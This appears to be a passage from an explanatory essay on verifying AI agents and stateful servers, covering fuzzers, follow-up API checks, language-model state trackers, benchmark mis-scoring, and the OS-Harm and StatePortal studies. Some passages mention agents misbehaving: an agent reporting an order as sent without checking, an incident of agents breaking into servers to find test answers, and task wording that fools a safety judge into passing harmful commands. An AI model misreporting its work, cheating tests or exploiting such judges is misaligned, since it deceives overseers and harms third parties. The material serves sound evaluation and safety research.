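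Natella regards several of AFLNet's extra LightFTP states as redundant because the server's long-lived memory is the same in all of them. One of them is 257, "Directory created", but the disk now has a new folder, and a second request to create it would normally fail. Similarly, if the florist's server writes each charge to a database and keeps no record of it in long-lived memory, StateAFL would treat the roses and lilies as the same state.

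SGFuzz also needs the source code, but it looks for variables instead of copying memory. Programmers often record a server's progress in a variable that can have only certain named values, such as `IDLE` or `SEND_BODY`. *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (Ba, Böhme and colleagues, 2022) reports finding such variables in all 50 widely used protocol implementations examined. SGFuzz adds an instruction wherever the program gives one of these variables a new value, and builds a tree of the resulting sequences of values.

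About a third of the variables it picked in eight programs were settings or error codes rather than state variables. This did little harm, because such variables rarely change during a run, and 99.5% of the entries in the trees came from state variables.

SGFuzz covered 2.2% more branches than libFuzzer, the program it extends, and exposed known state-dependent bugs about twice as fast. This is a better comparison than the one with AFLNet, in which SGFuzz went through an average of 260 times as many state sequences. That average is misleading because it covers four servers, and on one of them AFLNet went through only one sequence, which gives a ratio of 930. The other three ratios range from about 2.5 to 99. The researchers also counted sequences of SGFuzz's own variables, and AFLNet lost time by restarting the server after every test.

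If the florist's code has a variable with the values `CHARGED` and `FAILED`, SGFuzz could distinguish the roses from the lilies. But Ba and colleagues note that SGFuzz's tree doesn't track changes to databases or files. They let such changes build up from one test to the next, and 3 of the 10 new state-dependent bugs they found resulted from this buildup.

### Which calls must come first

RESTler works from outside the server. According to *REST-ler* (2018), it reads an API's description in the Swagger format, now called OpenAPI, and infers which requests depend on others. One request depends on another if it needs a value that the other can supply. An OpenAPI description lists the API's operations, their inputs and outputs, and the codes they can return, according to *Automated Test Generation for REST APIs* (2022).

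*Pythia* (2020), a paper on a later tool, gives an example from the code-hosting service GitLab. One request creates a project, another creates a branch in that project, and a third makes a commit, which records a change to the files. The second and third requests need the project's ID, so the project must exist first. In the florist's API, a request for an order's payments needs the number the service returns when someone places the order.

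RESTler also learns from the replies which sequences of requests the service accepts, because a description may leave out some rules. For example, suppose the florist doesn't allow customers to change an order after dispatch. A request to change a dispatched order could include every ID it needs, so RESTler would learn the rule from the service's rejection.

| Tool | Evidence of state | Access needed | Roses and lilies |
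|---|---|---|---|
| AFLNet | Response codes | Network access and a parser for the codes; also the server program, to measure code coverage | Same state |
| StateAFL | Long-lived memory | Source code | Different only if the charge leaves a trace in that memory |
| SGFuzz | Variables with named values | Source code | Different if such a variable records the payment |
| RESTler | Dependencies between calls, and which sequences work | API description and network access | Can request both payment lists, but doesn't know what they should contain |

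None of these tools would report the unpaid lily order as a mistake. They infer state to reach more of a server's behavior and trigger crashes or errors, and an unpaid order may cause neither. The tester has to supply the rule that every confirmed order should have one charge and find an API call that shows whether it does.

### Follow-up calls

A follow-up call can distinguish the roses from the lilies only if its response differs between them. Like any other request, it may also change the state it is meant to check.

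| Follow-up call | Roses | Lilies | Tulips | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /orders/{id}` | Confirmed | Confirmed | Processing, later failed | Marks the order as viewed |
| `GET /orders/{id}/payments` | One charge of £45 | No charges | No charges | Makes the florist retry a failed payment |
| `GET /jobs/88` | Not applicable | Not applicable | Running, later failed | Uses up part of the tester's request limit |
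| `POST /orders/{id}/refund` | Refund made | Error, nothing to refund | Error, nothing to refund | Gives the money back |

Reading the lily order again doesn't reveal the error, because the florist's system has stored the wrong status. The payment list shows the difference. A refund request would also show it, but would undo the charge on the roses, so a tester should use it only on a test account, after all the other checks.

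A `GET` request is supposed to read data without changing it, but developers don't always follow this convention. Suppose the florist's system retries failed payments whenever someone opens the payment list. If the payment for the lilies had failed, the tester's check would itself trigger the charge, and the order would pass the test even though it had been unpaid until then.

Sending the original order again is even riskier, because the florist may deliver two bunches of lilies. Some services prevent this by letting the sender attach a unique key to a request. If the same key arrives twice, the service returns the original reply without placing another order, so the tester only gets the same uninformative `200 OK` again.

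If the API had no payment list, a tester who wanted to avoid refunds would need other evidence, such as the payment company's records for a test card.

### Waiting for delayed effects

One call soon after the order can confirm that the florist has charged for the roses, but confirming that it hasn't charged for the lilies takes longer, because an empty payment list may only mean that the charge is late. If the florist promises to charge every card within a minute, the tester has to wait that long before treating an empty list as a failure.

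The tester has to check the tulips repeatedly, because the job's status changes at an unknown time. If the tester checks every 30 seconds, the fourth check shows the failure, 120 seconds after the order. Checking every 5 seconds reveals it after 100 seconds but takes 20 calls. With the slower schedule and one payment check each for the roses and lilies, the test needs 6 extra calls and two minutes. A thousand such tests, run one after another, would involve over 33 hours of waiting. Running them in parallel takes less time but the same number of calls, and may exceed the service's request limit.

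The tester also needs a deadline. If the job is still running when the deadline passes, the result is unknown, and counting it as a pass would hide jobs that fail later. Some services avoid repeated checks by sending a message when a job ends, but the tester then has to run a server to receive it.

The agent should have checked the job before telling the office manager that the tulips were on their way, even though it didn't cause the shortage. A test that ends when the agent stops can't show whether the agent's statement was true.

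Fuzzers have similar trouble with timing. Pham and colleagues noticed that the effect of an altered message sometimes appeared only in later responses, so their fuzzer AFLNet always sends the rest of the conversation after making a change. On LightFTP, the command that lists a folder starts a worker thread. Memory contents vary with how that thread starts, so Natella's fuzzer StateAFL recorded several states where one would have been enough. Natella also had to add a delay between messages to the remote login server OpenSSH to make its memory more predictable.

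Changes left over from one test can affect the next. According to *SnapFuzz* (2022), AFLNet's users have to write scripts that clean up the server's files between runs. A tester of the real florist can't restart the server or restore its data, and can at best cancel each order through the API. Cancelling adds calls and may leave the cancelled order in the account's history.

### A language model in place of the database

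*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, by Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal (February 2026), introduces proxy state-based evaluation, a way to judge agents by the final state, as *τ-bench* does, without building a database. They cite AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps that took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code to build. Their method instead uses a language model to infer what the database would contain.

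Each of the 208 scenarios involves shopping or managing an account, and specifies the user's goal, the initial facts in the database, the expected final state and the expected behavior of the agent. One model simulates the user, and others simulate the tools that the agent calls. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker records the inferred contents of the database, called the proxy state. At the end, a judge model compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the expected final state and behavior.

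With simplified symbols, the update rule is

`p(t, k) = f_state(h(t, k))`

Here `p(t, k)` is the proxy state after tool call `k` in turn `t`, `f_state` is the tracker, and `h(t, k)` is the full history up to that point. The tracker works from the full history each time. If it updated its previous answer instead, one error might carry over into every later state. The proxy state changes only when a call writes data and the tool's output indicates success.

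The researchers checked several parts of the system.

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts and the judge on whether the agent completed the goal | 82.7% |
| Agreement on whether a simulated tool invented information | 94.7% |
| Agreement on whether the simulated user invented information | 94.7% |
| Proxy states that were correct, according to a majority of three people | 92% of 50 |
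| Runs in which a simulated tool invented information | 1.33% |
| The same, with GPT-4o as a weaker state tracker | 3.61% |
| Runs in which the simulated user invented information | 0.67% |

Chuang and colleagues report that people and the judge agreed more than 90% of the time. This is true of the average of the three agreement figures, but agreement on goal completion, which determines an agent's score, was not above 90%.

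Even 82.7% may be too high. The researchers define it as the share of conversations on which both experts and the judge agreed, but they used 50 conversations, and 82.7% of 50 isn't a whole number. The figure would fit an average of the agreement rates for the three pairs of raters, with 124 agreements in 150 comparisons. In that case, all three agreed on only 37 conversations, or 74%. Some of the disagreements would be between the two experts, so the judge's error rate could be lower than 26%.

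Scores also depend on which models fill the other roles. GPT-5 completed 85.8% of the goals in the default setup but 75.8% in one where Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. The five models in this comparison ranked in the same order in three setups, so the method seems more reliable for ranking agents than for estimating their success rates.

A more basic limit of the 92% figure is that the tools are simulated, so there is no real database to compare with the proxy state. The figure shows only how often people who read the same conversation agreed with the tracker's conclusion. With the real florist, those readers could all agree that the lilies were paid for when they weren't.

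### How an inferred state can repeat the agent's mistake

Suppose a tester uses a state tracker with the florist's real API. The agent receives `confirmed` for the lilies and tells the office manager that the order is paid. The tracker reads the same reply, along with the agent's message, and records the lilies as paid. The judge checks for a paid order in the proxy state, finds one and passes the run. The three models agree because they all relied on the same misleading reply.

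The rule about successful writes doesn't prevent this, because the reply does indicate success. Rereading the whole history doesn't help either, because nothing in it shows that the charge is missing. StateAct's finish gate could read the right files and still repeat the agent's reasoning, but here even perfect reasoning couldn't show whether the florist had charged the card.

The tracker might correctly record the tulip order as accepted. But it updates the proxy state only after a tool call, so if the agent makes no more calls, the proxy state will still show an accepted order after the job has failed.

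An agent can also introduce an error through its own requests. In the PayPal benchmark, the agent writes to the simulated tools in ordinary language, and the check for invented information accepts anything that the scenario's facts or the agent's request supports. If the agent asks for a refund on "the £60 lilies" when they cost £38, a simulated tool might repeat the £60, and the tracker might then record it. The judge could still catch the error if the scenario's author included the right amount in the expected final state, but may miss it otherwise.

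A tester can reduce these risks by giving the tracker the tool replies without the agent's summary, and by telling it to record a value as unknown when no reply establishes it. The tracker would then record the lilies' payment status as unknown, and the tester could request the payment list after the agent finishes. This makes follow-up calls necessary again, but only for values that the replies don't establish.

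### When the replies match but the records don't

A simpler check compares the agent's replies with those saved from a correct run. It doesn't need a language model and always gives the same verdict on the same replies. The comparison has to ignore order numbers and times, which differ between correct runs, and without them the replies for the lilies and the roses are identical. If the saved run is a successful order of lilies, the unpaid order also passes.

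A test that compares replies can also fail a correct run. One agent might order roses from a florist with a single request, while another adds them to a basket and then checks out. The florist's service sends the two agents different replies but stores the same order. If a tracker combines each run's replies into one inferred description of the result, the test can compare those descriptions instead and treat the runs as equal.

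A reply can also contain the right value when the database doesn't. Suppose the agent adds a card to the roses with the message "Happy 40th birthday from everyone on the third floor". The florist's server copies the message from the request into its reply, so the reply matches the saved reply exactly. But the database keeps only the first 30 characters, and the card will read "Happy 40th birthday from every". Requesting the order again would reveal the shortened message if the server reads it from the database, but not if the server returns a temporary copy of the earlier reply.

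Even an accurate reply about the roses doesn't show whether the agent's request also changed another order, as in the web shop example. To look for such changes through the API, a tester can download every order before and after the task and compare the two lists. For an account with 2,000 past orders, at 100 orders per page, that takes 20 calls before and 20 after. This resembles a database comparison but covers only the fields the API returns and the orders the account can access, so the two lists would still match if the request changed another customer's order.

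## Wrong verdicts, and tests that check both stored state and the screen

Any of these tests can accept a bad run (a false pass, as with the unpaid lilies) or reject a good one (a false failure). Checking the screen as well as the stored data can catch some false passes, but it can also cause false failures.

### How often benchmarks reject a good run

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, rechecked 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control blocked it.

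In one WebArena task, the agent had to list which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker marked the answer wrong. An OSWorld task about the battery percentage was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery.

| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Failures rechecked | Good runs rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
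|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final files and application state | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer, compared with a reference answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | Records in the business software ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

WorkArena's clean result seems to be only limited evidence for reading stored records, because OSWorld's checkers also read stored state and rejected eight good runs. In those runs, the agent had reached a valid solution that the checker didn't allow for. The WorkArena sample is also small. If one in eight of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time.

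GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed all 150 runs, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run the models disagreed on. For those 104 runs, the four estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, so 15.3% is only a rough figure.

Screenshots helped the models find the checkers' mistakes. Without them, GPT-5.5 identified 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude identified 6 instead of 10.

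The share of failure verdicts that are wrong will probably rise as agents improve, because even a better agent can't complete a broken task. Suppose 5 tasks in a benchmark of 100 are broken. If an agent fails 45 of the other tasks, 10% of its failure verdicts are wrong. If it fails only 5 of the others, the share rises to 50%.

### Evidence on false passes

Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't measure false passes. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed every run that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed and found no false passes. Among the runs that the scripts had failed, two annotators agreed on 34 false failures, so these scripts, at least, tended to be too strict. In one false failure, the agent added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

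Model judges can be too lenient. In a case from *OSReward* (2026), an agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file. The formula returned zero, although the source data on the screen clearly wasn't zero. Several model judges accepted the run, but the human label was "failure".

People make this kind of mistake too. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs that other people had labeled successful and rejected 8 of them. One task asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one with a phone screenshot.

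### Harm that leaves no trace in the final state: OS-Harm

A check of the final state can miss harmful steps. A safety test should not pass an agent that writes a threatening message on the screen at a user's request, even if the agent then closes the window without saving or sending it.

OS-Harm, a 2025 safety benchmark that uses OSWorld's environment, includes 150 runs that people labeled safe or unsafe. A third involve deliberate misuse by the user, a third involve prompt injection, and a third involve the model's own mistakes or misbehavior. A language model judges whether the agent behaved unsafely and, if so, at which step, based on the agent's reasoning at every step and a description of the final screen. Starting a harmful task counts as unsafe even if the agent doesn't finish it.

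Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, reproduced the published results for this judge. Its verdicts matched human labels on 84% of the runs. Of the 41 runs it flagged, people had labeled 39 unsafe, but it missed 22 of the 61 unsafe runs. Its warnings were therefore much more reliable than its verdicts that a run was safe.

The researchers then added a second judge that couldn't read the record of the run but could inspect the machine afterwards with read-only tools. They used the same DeepSeek model for both judges and compared them on 147 runs.

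| Rule for flagging a run | Unsafe runs caught, of 61 | Harmless runs flagged, of 86 | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge of the run's record flags it | 41 | 6 | 26 |
| Judge of the final state flags it | 39 | 14 | 36 |
| Either judge flags it | 47 | 15 | 29 |

The judge that read the record caught eight unsafe runs that the state judge missed. In most of them, the agent had obeyed a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged. The state judge caught six that the other judge missed. The table may understate how well the state judge did, because people had labeled the runs from the record and could have overlooked damage visible only on the machine.

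In a set of browser tests where agents stole card details or damaged a user's profile, the state judge caught 21 of 22 harmful runs, while the judge of the record caught 5. But in a separate set of file tests, the state judge missed a run in which the agent deleted documents, because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A before-and-after comparison under Agent-Diff's closed-world rule would have shown the deletion.

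Giving one judge both the record and the tools worked less well than combining two separate verdicts. On OS-Harm, the single judge caught 69% of the unsafe runs, compared with 77% for the "either" rule. It also made about half as many tool calls as the state judge (12.6 per run versus 24.1). A model seems to check less when it already has an account of what happened.

The record of a run can also mislead a judge. In a small experiment, the researchers kept the agent's harmful command the same but added wording to the task that presented the action as authorized. The judge that read the record then caught 1 of 6 runs instead of 4, while the judge that checked the stored state caught all 6 both times. The samples are too small to show how large the effect is, but an attacker who writes the task could exploit it.

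*OS-Sentinel* (2025) combines similar evidence for phone agents. Fixed rules detect changes to the system, and a vision model checks for harm that depends on context.

### Starting a test deep inside an application: StatePortal

Flagging a run if either judge objects means passing it only if both approve. StatePortal, by Peng and colleagues, applies this rule to ordinary software tests and also prepares their starting states.

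Some behavior is hard to test because it takes so long to reach. In the sliding-tile game 2048, a player wins by merging two 1024 tiles. In the researchers' simulated games, a simple strategy reached a 256 tile about 43% of the time and a 512 tile almost never. To check the winning move, a tester needs a way to start the game with two 1024 tiles on the board.

StatePortal gives a language model a written test case and read-only access to the application's source code. The model works out how the application stores its state, then writes a checkpoint containing the state to restore, the actions to test and the results it expects. Separate tests hidden from the model check whether the checkpoint is right. To load checkpoints, each application needs a small interface for reading and setting its state. Another agent writes this interface once for each application.

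The researchers tried this on 61 tasks in ten applications, including games, LibreOffice and Blender. An agent working from the screen completed none of the tasks when it started at the application's opening screen, and 10.4% when it started from a restored checkpoint. StatePortal, which performs the tested action through code, completed 27.5%. With the newer GPT-6 Astra, the three figures were 0%, 14.2% and 30.6%.

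So most attempts still failed, usually because StatePortal had not produced the right starting state. But a working checkpoint can be reused without calling a model. The researchers replayed 112 checkpoints a total of 1,361 times this way, and 98.9% of the replays gave the original verdict.

### A visual check that can only reject

Loading a state through code can set the right stored values but leave the screen displaying incorrectly. StatePortal therefore checks both the stored values and the screen at the start and end of the test.

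| Stored state | Screen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pass |
| Right | Wrong | Fail |
| Wrong | Right | Fail |
| Wrong | Wrong | Fail |

A test must pass the state check, and the visual check can only turn a pass into a fail. If the stored state is wrong, StatePortal therefore fails the test without running the visual check, which saves a model call.

For the visual check, a vision model compares the screen with a reference image and a list of what must, must not and may appear. It ignores harmless variation, such as where the game 2048 places a new tile, and the state check covers exact values. At the start of a test, StatePortal usually pauses the application during the visual check so that the test continues from the state the model approved.

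To test the visual check, the researchers took 40 screens with the correct stored state and made two damaged versions of each, one blank and one striped. The model rejected all 40 blank screens and 37 of the 40 striped ones. The state check alone would have passed all 80.

The model also rejected 2 of 80 undamaged screens. Both were starting screens from 2048, so it wrongly rejected 5% of the 40 starting screens. At that rate, one correct test in twenty would fail before the tested action began.

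These screens are an easy test because a blank screen is obvious. The researchers used other models instead of people to produce the reference labels. That matters little for the damaged screens, which the researchers damaged on purpose, but it makes the model's overall accuracy of 96% less certain.

But blank screens occur in practice. The researchers altered saved games in a space game and found 67 distinct defects, 45 of which were blank or nearly blank screens. In these cases the game loaded without an error and every state check passed. A player could see one of these defects by loading a save from an older version.

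Real visual defects can be much smaller. One version of the notebook program JupyterLab displayed white text on an almost white label, yet all the existing tests passed. StatePortal's checkpoints brought the faulty and repaired versions to the same point, and a pixel comparison distinguished them. The comparison distinguished the versions for 7 of 8 such defects, but it used reference images from both versions, so somebody already had to know where each defect was.

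For each test, the visual check needs reference images, a list of requirements and up to two model calls. It skips the model calls if the screen exactly matches the reference.

### What a final check hides: OSWorld-Pro

A final check gives the same score to an agent that fails at the first step of a task and one that fails at the last. *OSWorld-Pro* distinguishes them by giving each task an average of 9.2 subgoals, which the agent has to complete in order. GPT-5.6 Sol judges each run from its screenshots and actions. A task counts as complete if the agent achieves every subgoal that people have marked as possible.

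Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of OSWorld-Pro tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The 7.7-point difference doesn't show how many failures OSWorld's final checks miss, because the tasks are different. An OSWorld-Pro task uses 3.45 applications on average, compared with 1.34 for OSWorld.

The subgoal results are better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of the tasks, almost the same share as Opus 5, but 93.1% of the possible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. Opus 5 probably tended to leave more of a task unfinished when it failed.

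Subgoals can also reveal problems in successful runs. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point took 59 steps that made no progress. A final check would have recorded only a success. Only 39% of clicks by the open model Minimax M3 made progress, compared with 78% of its keyboard actions.

A final check may also miss cheating. The researchers cite a 2026 security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other companies' servers to find the answers to a test.

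Judging all 305 runs cost about $250, or 82 cents per run. The judge agreed with human annotators on 94.1% of the subgoals, close to the 95.6% agreement between two people. It was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. The researchers therefore used people's judgments of which subgoals were possible to calculate the scores.

Even with 94.1% agreement, the judge can give wrong verdicts on whole tasks. If its errors were independent, it would judge all nine subgoals of a typical task correctly only about 58% of the time. The errors probably occur together in difficult runs, so the true figure is probably higher. Still, one mistaken "not completed" fails a good run, and this is more likely in tasks with more subgoals.

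### When another check makes the results worse

A tester can estimate whether a visual check will reduce the number of wrong verdicts. `p` is the share of runs passing the state check that have a broken screen, `c` is the share of those the visual check catches, and `r` is the share of good runs it wrongly rejects. If the state check makes no other mistakes, adding the visual check reduces the number of wrong verdicts only when

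`p × c > (1 − p) × r`

In StatePortal's experiment with damaged screens, `c` was 77/80 and `r` was 2/80. With those values, the visual check helps if more than about 2.5% of runs have a broken screen.

Suppose 1,000 runs pass the state check and 100 of them have a broken screen. The visual check catches about 96 of those and wrongly rejects 22 or 23 good runs, so adding it reduces wrong verdicts from 100 to about 26. If only 10 runs have a broken screen, the visual check catches nearly all of them but wrongly rejects about 25 good runs, so wrong verdicts rise from 10 to about 25.

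Similarly, flagging an OS-Harm run if either judge objected reduced missed unsafe runs from 20 to 14 but increased total wrong verdicts from 26 to 29. That may be a good trade in a safety test, where missing harm is usually worse than investigating a harmless run.

Strict rules also make sense for choosing training data. *Fara-1.5* (2026) accepts a run for training only if three verifiers pass it. One checks that the agent completed the task, another that it worked efficiently, and the third that it asked the user when it should have. Wrongly rejecting a run wastes some data, while wrongly accepting one could train the model to behave badly. But in a benchmark, wrongly rejected runs lower an agent's score and may change its rank.

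A visual check that can only reject runs also cannot correct the verdict when a state check has failed a good run. In the audit, screenshots helped reviewers identify such runs, but StatePortal would never check their screens. To find both kinds of error, a tester has to let new evidence overturn a failure as well as a pass.

*VeriCUA* (2026) gives examples of both corrections. In one run, an agent built a playback queue in the requested order. Two other judges failed the run, but the application's database confirmed that the queue was correct. In another run, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. The same two judges passed it, but the stored files showed the mistake. In a third run, the screen was the better evidence. Every other judge accepted a finished video, but a preview frame showed that the text was at the top instead of in the center.

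A person can instead review the runs on which the two judges disagree. On OS-Harm, Setia and colleagues found that the "either" rule gave the wrong verdict on 20% of runs. When they set aside the disagreements, which made up 16% of runs, the error rate on the rest was 15%.

Reviewing a sample of the runs on which the checks agree is also worthwhile, because the checks can miss the same error. Both judges missed 14 of OS-Harm's 61 unsafe runs. A visual check would probably not have caught most of the wrong results that StateAct's finish gate passed, because a wrong total can look as tidy on the screen as the right one.
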